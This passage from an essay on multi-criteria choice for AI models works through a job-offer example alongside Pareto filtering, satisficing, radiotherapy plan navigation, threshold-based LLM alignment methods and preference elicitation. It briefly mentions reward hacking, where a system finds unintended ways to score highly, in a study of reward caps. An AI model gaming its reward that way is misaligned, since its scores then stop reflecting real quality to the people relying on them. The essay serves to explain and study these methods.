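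The argument also works only if the weights between 0.3 and 0.7 are permissible. If the user accepted only 0.3 and 0.7, a split week of 60, 60 would lose by 69 to 60 at both weights. Levi requires the intermediate weights because he thinks people who suspend judgment should rule out as little as possible. He reports that Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, who share his standard, do not always require them. An ensemble of two reward models, weighted at 0.3 and 0.7, is enough to compare any pair of options, but it would never rank this split week first unless a third model, weighted at 0.5, were added.

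Levi objects that maximality weakens the standard of rational choice until it is hardly a standard, since a person may then choose an option that is not best on any view she takes seriously. A defender of maximality can answer that Levi cannot name the option she should have chosen instead. Move is best at one end of her range and Stay is best at the other, and she has not settled which end she is nearer to.

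Maximality is the safer rule for an assistant, because the user can quickly read past an option that should have been removed but may never again think of one that was removed wrongly. Levi's own account gives another reason to keep the split week on file, since he accepts that an option can be prohibited in a choice among three but permissible in a choice between two. If the new employer withdrew the full-time post but still offered the split week, the user would be choosing between Stay and the split week, and the split week would come first at weights from 0.3 to about 0.36. An assistant that had deleted the split week would have to remember to restore it.

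### Whether removing a compromise is a form of aggregation

Levi's standard does not pick a weight, so it does not fully aggregate. But the calculation that removed the split week assumed that every permissible way of valuing the options is a weighted sum. In a weighted sum, a point of care is worth the same whether it raises her father's care from 20 to 21 or from 89 to 90. A daughter might well think the increase from 20 to 21 matters far more.

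Suppose she multiplies the two scores, which penalises a very low score on either. Stay and Move then come to 1,800 each and the split week to 2,025, so the compromise ranks first. *Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of Levi's 1986 book, defines the admissible options as those that rank best under some permissible way of evaluating them, and it doesn't require the evaluation to be a sum. If multiplying is permissible for her, the split week is admissible by Levi's standard, and the assistant excluded it only because of the formula it chose.

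The same assumption appears when we compare the split week with a coin toss between Stay and Move. The toss gives an average score of 55 on care and 55 on work, which beats the split week on both. A delivery company that chooses between two routes thousands of times can alternate and get results near the average. This user chooses only once, so she would end up with either 90 on care and 20 on work or 20 on care and 90 on work, the two outcomes she finds hard to bear.

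An assistant that deletes the split week because of its weighted totals assumes something about the user's values that she did not tell it, even though it does not assume how much of one criterion she would trade for the other. It could instead keep the option and note that no fixed weighting of these scores ranks it first. If she still likes it, she has learned that she cares about avoiding a bad result on either criterion.

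### How long the list gets

Removing one option in four helps only modestly, and the filter removes a smaller share as the number of criteria grows. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) studies options whose scores are random and independent on each criterion. With *n* options and *d* criteria, an average of about (ln *n*)^(*d*−1) / (*d*−1)! options remain, and this approximation improves as *n* grows.

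The case of two criteria is easy to derive. Sort the options from best to worst on care. An option survives only if its work score is higher than that of every option before it. The first option always survives, the second has a 1 in 2 chance, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. For 1,000 options the chances add up to about 7.5, and the approximate formula gives 6.9. With five criteria the approximation gives 95, which is well short of the exact average of 157. The exact averages are:

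| Options listed | 2 criteria | 3 criteria | 4 criteria | 5 criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 28.8 | 76.5 | 157 |

The row for ten options is closer to an ordinary conversation. If the user adds money, friendships and her own health to care and work, making five criteria, the filter typically removes two of the ten options. With seven criteria, it removes fewer than one on average. Ilienko and Jin also identify the number of criteria at which the filter stops removing anything, which is about 20 for 1,000 options.

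Real criteria are rarely independent. Fewer options survive the filter when criteria tend to rise and fall together, and more survive when they conflict, as care and work do here. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) considers the extreme case, in which every option's scores add up to the same total, so a gain on one criterion always means a loss on another and no option dominates any other. The filter therefore helps least with the kind of conflict that led the user to ask for help.

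### Ways to shorten the list

A list of 157 options is too long for most people to use, so a designer will want to shorten it. Most ways of shortening it reintroduce a judgment about how the criteria compare.

Clustering groups options with similar scores and shows one from each group. It needs a measure of distance, and any distance across two criteria implies how much a point on one counts relative to a point on the other. On the current scales, an option at 50, 50 is closer to one at 60, 50 than to one at 50, 62. If whoever drew up the table had spread the care scores twice as far apart, the option at 50, 62 would be closer. Clustering can also hide details that matter. Two versions of the split week, one with two days at home and one with three, would probably fall into the same group, even if the father has hospital appointments on three days.

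A designer can instead show a few representative options spread along the tradeoff. Spacing them evenly depends on the scales, as clustering does. Some designers prefer "knee" points, where a further small gain on one criterion requires a large loss on another, but whether a gain looks small also depends on the scales. Showing only the best option for each criterion requires just a ranking of the options on that criterion, but it leaves out every compromise. In the job example, it would give Stay and Move.

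The user can provide information that narrows the range of weights. Suppose she decides that care should have a weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Stay then beats the split week at every weight in that range, by 48 to 45 at the low end, so maximality removes the split week too. A range of 0.55 to 0.7 would leave only Stay. This assumes she understands what the weights mean on these scales. If the assistant narrows the range itself to make the list manageable, it is choosing for her.

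### Moving along the tradeoff in radiotherapy

Hospitals already use a version of this rule to plan radiotherapy. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs around it, and these aims often conflict. In conventional planning, a dosimetrist, the specialist who designs the plan, weights the aims, runs an optimiser, inspects the result and tries again. The physician may first see the dose distribution when the plan arrives for approval.

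Craft (2013), in *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning*, reviews an alternative, Pareto surface navigation. The software first computes a set of plans, none of which can be improved on one aim without doing worse on another. The clinician explores them with sliders, one for each aim. For example, moving the bladder slider to lower the dose there immediately shows the effect on the tumour and the other organs. The software uses many weightings of the aims to compute the plans, but none to choose among them.

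The sliders work because the software can average the doses of two plans and show a result in between. The user with the job offer can't blend staying and moving that way. A split week scored 45, 45, well below the 55, 55 average of the two options.

Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, had physicians move the sliders themselves. The physicians made new plans for 12 patients with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer whom they had already treated at Massachusetts General Hospital, without seeing the original plans. They had about nine sliders for a prostate case and 15 for a brain case. Navigation took them 10 minutes on average for prostate and 16 for brain, and they got faster with practice. Staff estimated that in the usual process, physicians spent about 7 minutes on a prostate plan and 20 to 25 on a brain plan.

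The physicians chose different tradeoffs from the dosimetrists. In the prostate cases, they protected the rectum and bladder better and accepted lower coverage of the margin around the target. In one brain case, the physician exceeded a fixed limit on the dose to the brainstem to treat the tumour better, which dosimetrists usually would not do. Physicians may no longer want to keep a limit once they see how much it worsens the rest of the plan.

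Two weeks later the physicians compared their own plans with the original ones without knowing which was which. A second physician also judged the prostate plans.

| Who judged | Preferred the physician's plan | Preferred the original plan | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning physicians, brain | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Planning physician, prostate | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Second physician, prostate | 5 | 3 | 2 |

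The differences were not statistically significant, most of the preferences were slight, and the physicians considered every plan acceptable. The dosimetrists had also made the original plans by navigation, so the study compared two groups of people using sliders and did not test the sliders themselves. The results still do not support the idea that people who set a tradeoff themselves will later prefer it. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* also reports that the plan a physician reaches by navigation varies appreciably with experience.

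Comparisons with conventional planning are more favourable. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer*, two oncologists who did not know how each plan was made rated all nine navigated plans above the plans the clinic had approved. The two sets of plans came from different software, which may explain part of the difference. For stomach cancer, *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy* reports a median of 37 minutes of active planning, compared with 91 minutes for the conventional method.

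In *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025) replanned treatment for ten patients with throat cancer to spare the muscles used in swallowing. Average doses to those muscles fell by 2.0 to 3.4 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. However, doses within the target became less even, and three plans covered slightly too little of the low-dose region. Navigation took 27 minutes on average and the whole process took 40, which the researchers considered too long to do for every patient.

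They also ran the computation ten times for one patient with identical settings. Seven runs showed that a dose limit for some of the swallowing muscles was achievable, and three showed that it was not. A clinician working from one of those three runs would have given up on an achievable goal because the software had left out the options that met it.

Navigation takes time, which creates pressure to skip it. In *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used software that computes the tradeoffs and then automatically picks the plan that gives every objective equal emphasis. It produced a prostate plan in about ten minutes, and four dosimetrists found 82.5% of an early batch acceptable, some of them after minor changes. In *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation*, clinicians selected the automatically generated plan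 for treatment in 97% of cases. These results show that a default weighting can work well when experts broadly agree on what a good plan looks like, but the user with the job offer has no comparable expert agreement to rely on.

Physicians used the sliders in Müller and colleagues' study, but in Howard and colleagues' study a planner used them and no oncologist reviewed the plans. Neither team asked the patients, who may have strong views about how much risk to their ability to swallow they would accept in order to treat more of the nearby tissue. Howard and colleagues do suggest that the sliders could help oncologists and patients discuss this tradeoff.

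### Allocation rules, trained policies and language models

Wang describes one allocation rule in the liver study by Bertsimas and colleagues that ranks candidates across the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital. Raising the penalty keeps organs closer to that hospital. The researchers varied such settings across seven schemes and recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how sick the recipients were. The resulting curves show policymakers how many more deaths a further gain in fairness would bring.

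Reinforcement learning researchers face a similar choice about what to compute in advance. A system learns from rewards a policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, and researchers can keep a separate reward for each objective. If they don't know how a future user will weigh the objectives, they can train a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighting in some class. If the class includes only weighted sums, the set can omit compromises like the split week. Choosing between maximality and E-admissibility then means choosing which policies to train, and a user who wants the compromise may find that no policy was trained for it. Wang notes that researchers in this field usually use Pareto methods early on to remove dominated options, and then need another method to select the action.

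Developers of language models usually settle such tradeoffs before anyone uses the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, examined training data in which annotators had marked the better of two answers for each of several objectives. In one dataset, the more helpful answer was the less harmless one in 54% of the pairs. On such pairs, training for one objective works against the other. Their method has the model write and revise new answers, then trains it on those estimated to be better than both originals on every objective. When several new answers qualify, the method picks the one with the highest average reward, which gives the objectives equal weight.

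The user of such a model sees a single reply and no tradeoff. But searching for an answer that beats both originals would also be useful in a conversation, because a filter can only remove options and the best response to a hard choice is sometimes a new one. Suppose the assistant asks whether the father might move too, and the user, after talking to him, scores that option 85 on care and 88 on work. It beats Stay and Move by at least 16 points at every weight from 0.3 to 0.7, so the decision is no longer hard, even though her values still conflict.

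### Trivial advantages and grave losses

The same new option exposes a weakness in the plain dominance filter. Moving together with her father dominates the split week, but Stay remains on the list because it is 5 points better on care, though 68 points worse on work. Move also remains because it is 2 points better on work, though 65 points worse on care. The user sees three options, as if the choice among them were difficult.

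Wang makes the point with a more drastic pair of options, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each is better than the other in some respect, so both are Pareto-admissible, yet nobody would hesitate between them. Dominance depends only on which option is ahead on each criterion, not by how much.

Using her permissible weights solves this problem in the job example. Stay would beat the new option only if the weight on care were above about 0.93, and Move would beat it only if that weight were below 0.03. Both are far outside her range, so the new option would be the only one listed under either maximality or E-admissibility. The drawback is that the filter now depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. An assistant that doesn't know her range could at least show the size of each gain and loss next to the option. A minimum score on each criterion would also remove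 some extreme options, but someone would have to set it.

### Who chooses the criteria and the order

Whoever picks the criteria has considerable control over the list. Suppose the user adds money. The daily commute brings the higher salary without a second rent or a costlier flat, so it might score best on money and return to the list, however badly it does on care and work. Leaving a criterion out can remove options. If nobody mentions care, Move dominates every other option, and an assistant that had overlooked the father could present this as a result that uses no weights.

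A single criterion can also hide a weighting. The score of 90 for care already combines company, help in emergencies and lifts to the hospital, and someone had to decide how much each contributes. Müller and colleagues had the same problem when they found it hard to express with one slider what a physician wants for an organ, because the dose varies within the organ and lowering it in one spot may change it in another. Splitting care into its parts would make these judgments visible, but it would also lengthen the list, as the averages for random options show.

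The order of display matters too, if users give more attention to what they see first. Sorting by care puts Stay first, while sorting by work puts Move first. Alphabetical order also favours Move. Sliders have a similar problem, because they need a starting position. In the software that Howard and colleagues used, the planner has to supply an existing plan, which becomes the approximate centre of the range the clinician can explore. A user who makes only small adjustments will end up near the starting position the designer chose.

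Random order prevents an assistant from favouring one kind of option across many users, but each user still sees the options in one order. With two criteria, the assistant can avoid ranking the options by plotting them on a chart, with care on one axis and work on the other. In a chat or a spoken reply, one option has to come first, but the assistant can say which criterion it sorted by and offer to sort by the other.

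## Requiring a good-enough score on every criterion

A list of undominated options can include some that do very badly on one criterion. The user can remove them by setting a minimum score for each criterion and keeping only the options that meet them all. This rule goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Economic theory at the time assumed that a rational person ranks every outcome on one scale and picks the highest. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. One of his examples is a person comparing two jobs on salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, which may have no common scale. She can set an aspiration level for each, the lowest score she finds satisfactory, and look for a job that reaches them all. Economists now call this satisficing, and they call Simon's wider view of choice bounded rationality, a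 term that Competition Policy International traces to a book he published in 1957.

Under this rule, a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a score below the minimum on another. If both minimums are 40, an option that scores 39 for care and 100 for work fails, while one that scores 40 for each passes. Since the scores are rough estimates, an assistant should mention near misses like the first option.

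One clear advantage of minimums over weights is that they don't need a common unit. The user can state each one in the criterion's own terms, for example that someone must stay with her father at least four nights a week. Stretching the care scale changes the number for that requirement but not which options meet it.

### One option, none or several

The result depends heavily on where the user sets the minimums:

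| Minimum for care | Minimum for work | Options that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 40 | Split week |
| 50 | 50 | None |
| 20 | 20 | Stay, Move, Split week |
| 50 | 20 | Stay |
| 20 | 50 | Move |

With minimums of 40 and 40, only the split week passes, even though E-admissibility excludes it because no weighting of these scores ranks it first. The user doesn't have to set precise minimums, because any two above 20 and up to 45 give the same result. The assistant can tell her that the split week meets both her requirements, but it should also tell her that Stay offers 45 more points of care than the split week, and Move 45 more points of work.

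With minimums of 50 and 50, no option passes. The assistant can look for new options, or the user can lower a minimum. Simon noticed that people often look for new options. When he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring a large profit or ruin, they were reluctant to choose from the options he listed and tried to invent safer ones. With minimums of 20 and 20, three options pass, and the user still has to choose among them.

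The last two rows show that whoever sets the minimums can decide which of the three undominated options is recommended, because each is the only one to pass under some pair of minimums. An assistant with built-in minimums of 50 for care and 20 for work would recommend staying, even though its code contained no weights.

Setting a minimum also means taking a strong view about the tradeoff between care and work. If the user requires at least 40 for work, she rejects Stay however good it is for her father. Someone who hasn't settled how care and work trade off may not hold such a view. This user seems not to, because Stay comes first under some of her permissible weights. If an assistant presses her for minimums, she may make up numbers on the spot.

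Satisficing can also accept a plainly bad option. Minimums of 40 for care and 15 for work accept the daily commute and reject Move. The assistant should therefore remove dominated options first. If any option passed before this step, at least one will remain, because an option that beats a passing option on every criterion must also pass. Güth (2008), in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing*, reports a similar result for decisions made without probabilities. If some choice can guarantee that a person's aspirations are met, the choices that do so always include at least one optimal choice, though they usually include many others.

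### Which minimum to lower

Suppose the user wants at least 50 on both criteria and the assistant has found no new options. Stay becomes acceptable if the work minimum is lowered to 20, Move if the care minimum is lowered to 20, and the split week if both are lowered to 45. If the assistant makes any of these changes itself, it has decided the tradeoff for her.

Lowering both minimums by the same number of points can favor one option because of how the criteria are scaled. If the table had scored care from 0 to 10, the minimums would be 5 for care and 50 for work. Move would score 2 for care, so it would pass once both minimums had dropped by 3 points. The split week would need a drop of 5 points to pass on work.

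The economist Reinhard Selten described a more detailed procedure for people whose goals have no common measure. The person starts with an aspiration level for each goal, without knowing whether any option can meet them all. If no option can, she lowers the level for one goal, which Selten calls the retreat variable, by a step. If one can, she raises the levels in order of urgency until no further increase is feasible.

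In the job example, suppose she starts with both minimums at 50, changes them in steps of ten, and always lowers the work minimum when she has to lower one. She lowers it to 20, where Stay passes, then raises the care minimum to 90 and stops. If she always lowers the care minimum instead, she ends with Move. The procedure uses no exchange rate between care and work, but her choice of which minimum to lower determines the result.

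In *Experimental Results on the Process of Goal Formation and Aspiration Adaptation*, Selten studied how people set aspiration levels, the scores they treat as good enough. Participants ran a simulated monopoly for fifty periods, with a planning tool that showed whether any set of aspiration levels was feasible. People in this kind of experiment mostly adjusted their levels as aspiration adaptation theory predicts, and those who kept the same goals tended to do better. The task had a single measure of success, profit, so we can't infer from it whether people without such a measure would choose well this way.

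A similar tool could still help the user with the job offer. When no option meets her minimums of 50 and 50, it could show her all three ways of lowering them just enough for an option to pass. These lead to Stay, Move and the split week, so she is back to the list of undominated options, but she can now see how far each one falls short of her original minimums.

Simon suggested that people's aspirations fall when they struggle to find a satisfactory option and rise when they find one easily. This is plausible psychology, but an assistant should be careful about adjusting the user's standards in the same way. After a week of fruitless searching, the user might accept less care for her father because she is tired, and the assistant should not treat that as a considered change in her values.

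### When several options pass

According to Simon, people usually examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one, even if others would also pass. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate generally plays it without looking for another, which does no harm because every forced checkmate wins. With minimums of 20 and 20, however, an assistant that followed this rule would recommend whichever of Stay and Move it examined first.

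The assistant can avoid this by checking every option it already has before it reports any of them. The user's minimums can also affect when it stops looking for new options. If the minimums are 40 for both care and work, the split week passes, so the search may end there. The assistant would then never ask whether her father could move with her, an option that scored 85 for care and 88 for work. If both minimums are 50, nothing on the original list passes, so the assistant has a reason to keep looking.

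Other ways of picking one option require a judgement about the criteria. Picking the option with the highest total means using the weighted sum again. Raising both minimums together until one option remains selects the split week, as minimax regret does, but the result again depends on how someone scaled the scores. If the user has no further preference, the assistant can show her every option that passes and let her choose.

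### Thresholds in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to a language model as it writes. The method, SITAlign, maximises one objective, such as helpfulness, subject to thresholds on others, such as harmlessness. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates how the finished response would score on every objective if each token were chosen. It then raises the probability of tokens that lead to better scores, weighting each objective that has a threshold by a multiplier. The multiplier is zero if the response would score above the threshold.

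The researchers set the harmlessness threshold by scoring responses with a reward model, a program trained to predict human judgements, and asking GPT-4 which responses were harmless. Scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, which the researchers took as evidence that raising the score further was often unnecessary. But up to one in ten responses above the threshold could still be harmful, which may be too many in a sensitive setting.

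In tests where GPT-4 compared responses with a baseline, SITAlign beat a weighted-sum method by 22.3% on helpfulness while meeting its threshold for harmlessness. It also did about 10% better on helpfulness when the threshold was for humour. But the weighted-sum method scored higher on harmlessness in the first test and on humour in the second, so giving more weight to helpfulness might have produced much the same result as SITAlign.

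SITAlign sets minimums for some criteria and maximises another, so it still aggregates. In the job example, the recommendation depends on which criterion the designer chooses to maximise. The assistant recommends moving if it maximises work with a minimum of 20 for care, but staying if it maximises care with a minimum of 20 for work.

Some methods use thresholds and weights together. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes training with minimum scores on some objectives and weights for the rest. A user could then insist on a minimum level of care, but she would still need weights for salary, friendships and anything else without a minimum.

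### How a threshold becomes a weight

In reinforcement learning, no choice of weights can generally reproduce the effect of a threshold, as Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. When a rule uses several rewards, a single reward can rank every possible policy in the same order only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Threshold rules amount to one only in trivial cases.

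One of their rules, MaxSat, ranks policies by how many thresholds they meet. With thresholds of 40 and 40, the split week meets two and every other option meets one. With 50 and 50, Stay and Move meet one each and the split week meets none, so MaxSat ranks it below both. Counting thresholds implies a judgement that the criteria are equally important.

Weights can't reproduce the whole ranking, but they can help find the best policy under a constraint. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) do this for a language model in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They build on Safe RLHF, a form of constrained reinforcement learning that maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost of harmful responses within a budget. Their method, LARA, doesn't retrain the model. It uses sample responses to find a number λ that keeps the average cost within the budget, then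 scores each response as its helpfulness minus λ times its cost. The researchers call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness". Another procedure then uses the scores to select or steer responses.

Subtracting λ times the harm score from the helpfulness score lets a surplus on one criterion make up for a shortfall on the other. In the main test, λ was 0.6. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for harm, while another scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for harm. The first totals 4 and the second totals 8 − 0.6 × 5 = 5, so the more harmful response ranks higher. The limit on harm applies to the average over many prompts, so harmless answers to some people can offset a harmful answer to someone else.

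Suppose an assistant applies the same calculation to the job offer, maximising the average work score while requiring an average care score of at least 40, and may choose at random. Its best plan is to recommend staying with probability two sevenths and moving with probability five sevenths. Care then averages exactly 40 and work averages 70, well above the split week's 45. This plan trades one point of work for one point of care, which amounts to weighting them equally, although the user stated only a minimum for care. Oddly, it would also leave her with a care score of 20, half that minimum, five times out of seven. Simon's rule avoids this because it accepts an option only if every outcome it might lead to is satisfactory.

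LARA worked as intended in its designers' tests. Smaller values of λ exceeded the budget, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. When LARA picked the best of several complete responses, it gave the best balance among the methods that leave the model unchanged, although Safe RLHF did better. These results come from reward and cost models that scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, changing λ made little difference. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models, which suggests that it was largely rating overall quality. The SITAlign results rely on GPT-4 alone, so they may have a similar weakness.

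Chittepu and colleagues also describe stricter alternatives. One requires high confidence that a model will stay within the limit on harm, and another constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. Both protect people better against rare but serious harm, but they still maximise helpfulness once they satisfy the constraint.

### Agents that aim for an acceptable range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't maximise any of the user's criteria or combine them into one value. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains all the combinations of average results she would accept. For example, she can ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for no more than one euro each.

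Before acting, the agent estimates which average results it can achieve. With two criteria, it represents these averages as a triangle whose corners are the results of three simple plans. At each step it picks one candidate action freely and three others that pull the results towards the corners. It then chooses among the four at random, giving the freely picked action as much probability as it can while keeping the average within the aspiration set. After seeing the result, it updates its target for the remaining steps.

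This rule comes closest to not aggregating the user's values, provided she decides for herself which scores are acceptable and doesn't build in a rate of exchange between the values. Requiring at least 50 for care and at least 50 for work sets no such rate. Requiring the two scores to total at least 100 would trade care against work point for point, and it would accept Stay and Move but reject the split week.

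Aiming for an average causes the same problem as before. A fair coin toss between Stay and Move averages 55 on both criteria, so it satisfies the requirement of 50 on each even though neither option does. Dima and colleagues describe a version that can avoid this by letting the user set a minimum probability for each desired event. If she wants a 90% chance of at least 50 for care and a 90% chance of at least 50 for work, no mix of these options can meet both requirements, because only Stay meets the first and only Move meets the second. The agent would have to report that her request is infeasible.

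When several actions are acceptable, a designer's judgement can also influence which one the agent takes. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that stay close to a default policy or are less likely to lead to disorder if the agent fails. They propose combining such safety criteria into a weighted score and using it to make safer actions more likely. The user's criteria are kept separate from this score, but someone still has to choose its weights.

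### Whether taking less than the best can be rational

The standard objection to satisficing is that a rational person wouldn't knowingly choose something worse. Simon considers a man selling his house who would be very satisfied with either $16,000 or $25,000. If he has both offers at once, why would he accept the lower one?

Simon gives two main answers. The seller may receive offers one at a time and have to accept or reject each before seeing the next, or the extra money may matter so little to him that dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory is a good approximation. These answers support satisficing as a sensible way to save time and effort, but they don't explain why he should take the lower of two offers open at the same time.

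In some cases a person can calculate the best threshold. Suppose the seller expects one more offer tomorrow, equally likely to be $14,000 or $20,000, and will have to accept it if he waits. Waiting is worth $17,000 on average, so he should accept anything above that today. He is still maximising, using the threshold as a tool. The user with the job offer can't set her minimums this way unless she already has a rate for combining care and work, because she would need that rate to calculate the average value of waiting.

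A bolder defence of satisficing is that a person can have enough. The seller may need only $16,000 to buy his next house and have no use for more. The critic can reply that if the extra money is worth nothing to the seller, he has not chosen less than the best, and if it is worth something, he has turned down a benefit for no reason. The defender then has to claim that a person can recognise a benefit without being obliged to take it. Many people find this reasonable in everyday life, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that rational choice means following the strongest reasons.

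Ignoring how far a score exceeds the required level can make results worse. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports tests in which researchers capped a language model's reward, so that all scores above a certain level counted the same. The cap reduced reward hacking, where a system finds unintended ways to get a high score. But it also removed the distinction between the best answers and acceptable ones, and sometimes the results were worse than with no cap. A cap is useful when high scores are unreliable, but it discards useful information when they are accurate.

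The objection is much weaker when no option is best. A critic of the house seller can point to the $25,000 offer, but a critic of someone who chooses the split week can't point to a better option. Stay is better for her father and worse for her career, Move is the reverse, and her values don't settle which difference matters more. If she set the minimums of 40 herself, she can also explain why she rejected each alternative. Levi's standard would exclude the split week if she valued her options by weighted sums, but someone who insists on a minimum for each criterion has reason not to value them that way.

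The objection fully applies again once her father agrees to move with her. Moving together scores at least 40 points higher than the split week on both criteria, but both options meet a minimum of 40 on each. Satisficing alone gives her no reason to prefer the better option, so an assistant that stops at "good enough" would fail her on any view of her values.

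## Asking the user a question

In the job example, the best option, moving to the new city with her father, came from asking the user a question rather than from applying a filter or a minimum score. Decision theorists have a precise account of when such a question is worth asking. The account works well for questions about facts, but it is less convincing when the assistant asks about a tradeoff the user hasn't settled, because she may not have had a preference to report before she was asked.

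### What an answer is worth

An answer is worth having if it could lead to a better choice. To measure this, the assistant first calculates the expected total of the best option without asking. It then finds the best option after each possible answer and averages the expected totals of those options, weighted by how likely each answer is. The increase from the first figure to this average is the value of information, an idea that goes back to 1961 work by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. The assistant should ask if the increase outweighs the burden of asking.

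Suppose the user hasn't disclosed her weight for care, and the assistant thinks it is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If the assistant acts now, Stay and Move both have an expected total of 55. If it knew her weight, it would recommend Stay above 0.5 and Move below. The better option's total rises from 55 in the middle of the range to 69 at either end, and averages 62. Learning her weight would therefore raise the expected total by 7 points.

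She doesn't have to give a number. The question "does care matter at least as much as work?" is worth all 7 points. If she says yes, her weight on care averages 0.6 and Stay's expected total is 62. If she says no, Move's expected total is 62. A question with a different cutoff is worth less. Suppose the assistant asks whether her weight on care is at least 0.6. She has a one in four chance of saying yes, which leads to Stay at 65.5, and a three in four chance of saying no, which leads to Move at 58.5. The average is 60.25, so this question is worth 5.25 points.

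The burden a question places on the user has to be measured in the same points. Someone must therefore decide how much care or work a minute of her attention is worth, and she hasn't specified that trade-off either.

Asking about facts can be worth more than knowing her weight exactly. At a weight of 0.5, moving together with her father scores 86.5, which is 31.5 points more than Stay or Move. If there is a one in four chance that he would agree, asking whether he would is worth about 7.9 points.

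Most systems evaluate one question at a time because, as *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) explains, finding the best sequence of questions would be ideal but is very difficult computationally. This shortcut can miss questions that are only worth asking together. Suppose moving together works only if her father agrees and a clinic in the new city accepts him, each of which has a one in three chance, and a failed attempt would leave her with a total of 30. After one favourable answer, the attempt has an expected total of about 49, still below 55, so neither question seems worth asking on its own, even though asking both is worth 3.5 points.

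### Asking about the worst shortfall

The calculation above needs a probability for every possible weight. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, describe a method that needs only a range. For each option, it finds the weight at which that option falls furthest short of the best one. This shortfall is the option's maximum regret, and the method recommends the option with the smallest. The shortfalls in the job example are:

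| Option | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 28 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Move | 0 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Split week | 24 | 10 | 24 | 24 |
| Daily commute | 46.5 | 27.5 | 36.5 | 46.5 |

The method recommends the split week because its worst shortfall is 24 points, compared with 28 for the next-best option, although no weighting of these scores ranks it first. If 24 points is too much to risk, the assistant asks a question that could reduce the shortfall. The only unknown is her weight, so the obvious question is whether it is above or below 0.5, the midpoint of its range. Either answer cuts the worst shortfall to zero, because Stay is best at every weight above 0.5 and Move is best at every weight below it.

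The choice of question matters more when there are many unknowns. Boutilier and colleagues simulated car-rental customers whose preferences were each described by 150 unknown numbers. Their preferred strategy asks only about features of the option it would currently recommend and of the option that could beat it by the most. The worst shortfall started at about 18% of the best achievable value, fell below 2% after 80 questions, and was almost zero within 160. A simpler strategy that always asked about the most uncertain number did much worse because it wasted questions on combinations of features that no available car had.

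Boutilier and colleagues also suggest asking the user to compare those two options directly, though they did not test this. In the job example, the assistant could ask whether she prefers the split week to staying. Suppose she does, because she can't bear the thought of either extreme. If her values were a weighted sum, this preference would mean that her weight on care is below about 0.36. At any weight in that range, Move is at least 20 points ahead of the split week, so the method would now recommend moving, even though she favoured the compromise to avoid both extremes.

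Critics of minimax regret also point out, and Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge, that the ranking of two options can depend on a third. If the employer withdraws the full-time post but still offers the split week, staying falls short by at most 4 points and the split week by up to 24. The method then recommends staying, so its advice has changed because the user lost an option she wasn't going to take.

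A small shortfall also gives the assistant little information about future choices. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, a study of heart transplant policy, warns that low regret over one set of options does not mean the system has learned a person's weights. If the user says that care matters at least as much as work, Stay's shortfall is zero, but her weight on care could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If the employer then improved the split week to 60 on both criteria, Stay could be 5 points behind it or 9 points ahead, and the assistant would have to ask again.

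Of the two methods, minimax regret better suits a user who hasn't settled her tradeoff, because she has a range of possible weights but no probabilities for them. However, every question in this method is still meant to narrow that range.

### When the question creates the preference

Both methods assume that the user's answer reports a weight she already has. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes a large body of research suggesting that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. Ways of asking that should produce the same ordering of options often produce systematically different ones. Slovic therefore asks in what sense preferences exist at all. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson reviewed similar evidence in 1992.

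The best-known experiments use pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet when asked to pick one to play, but set a higher price on the riskier bet when asked what each is worth. A likely explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. An assistant that asks "what salary would make up for leaving your father?" could draw attention to money in the same way.

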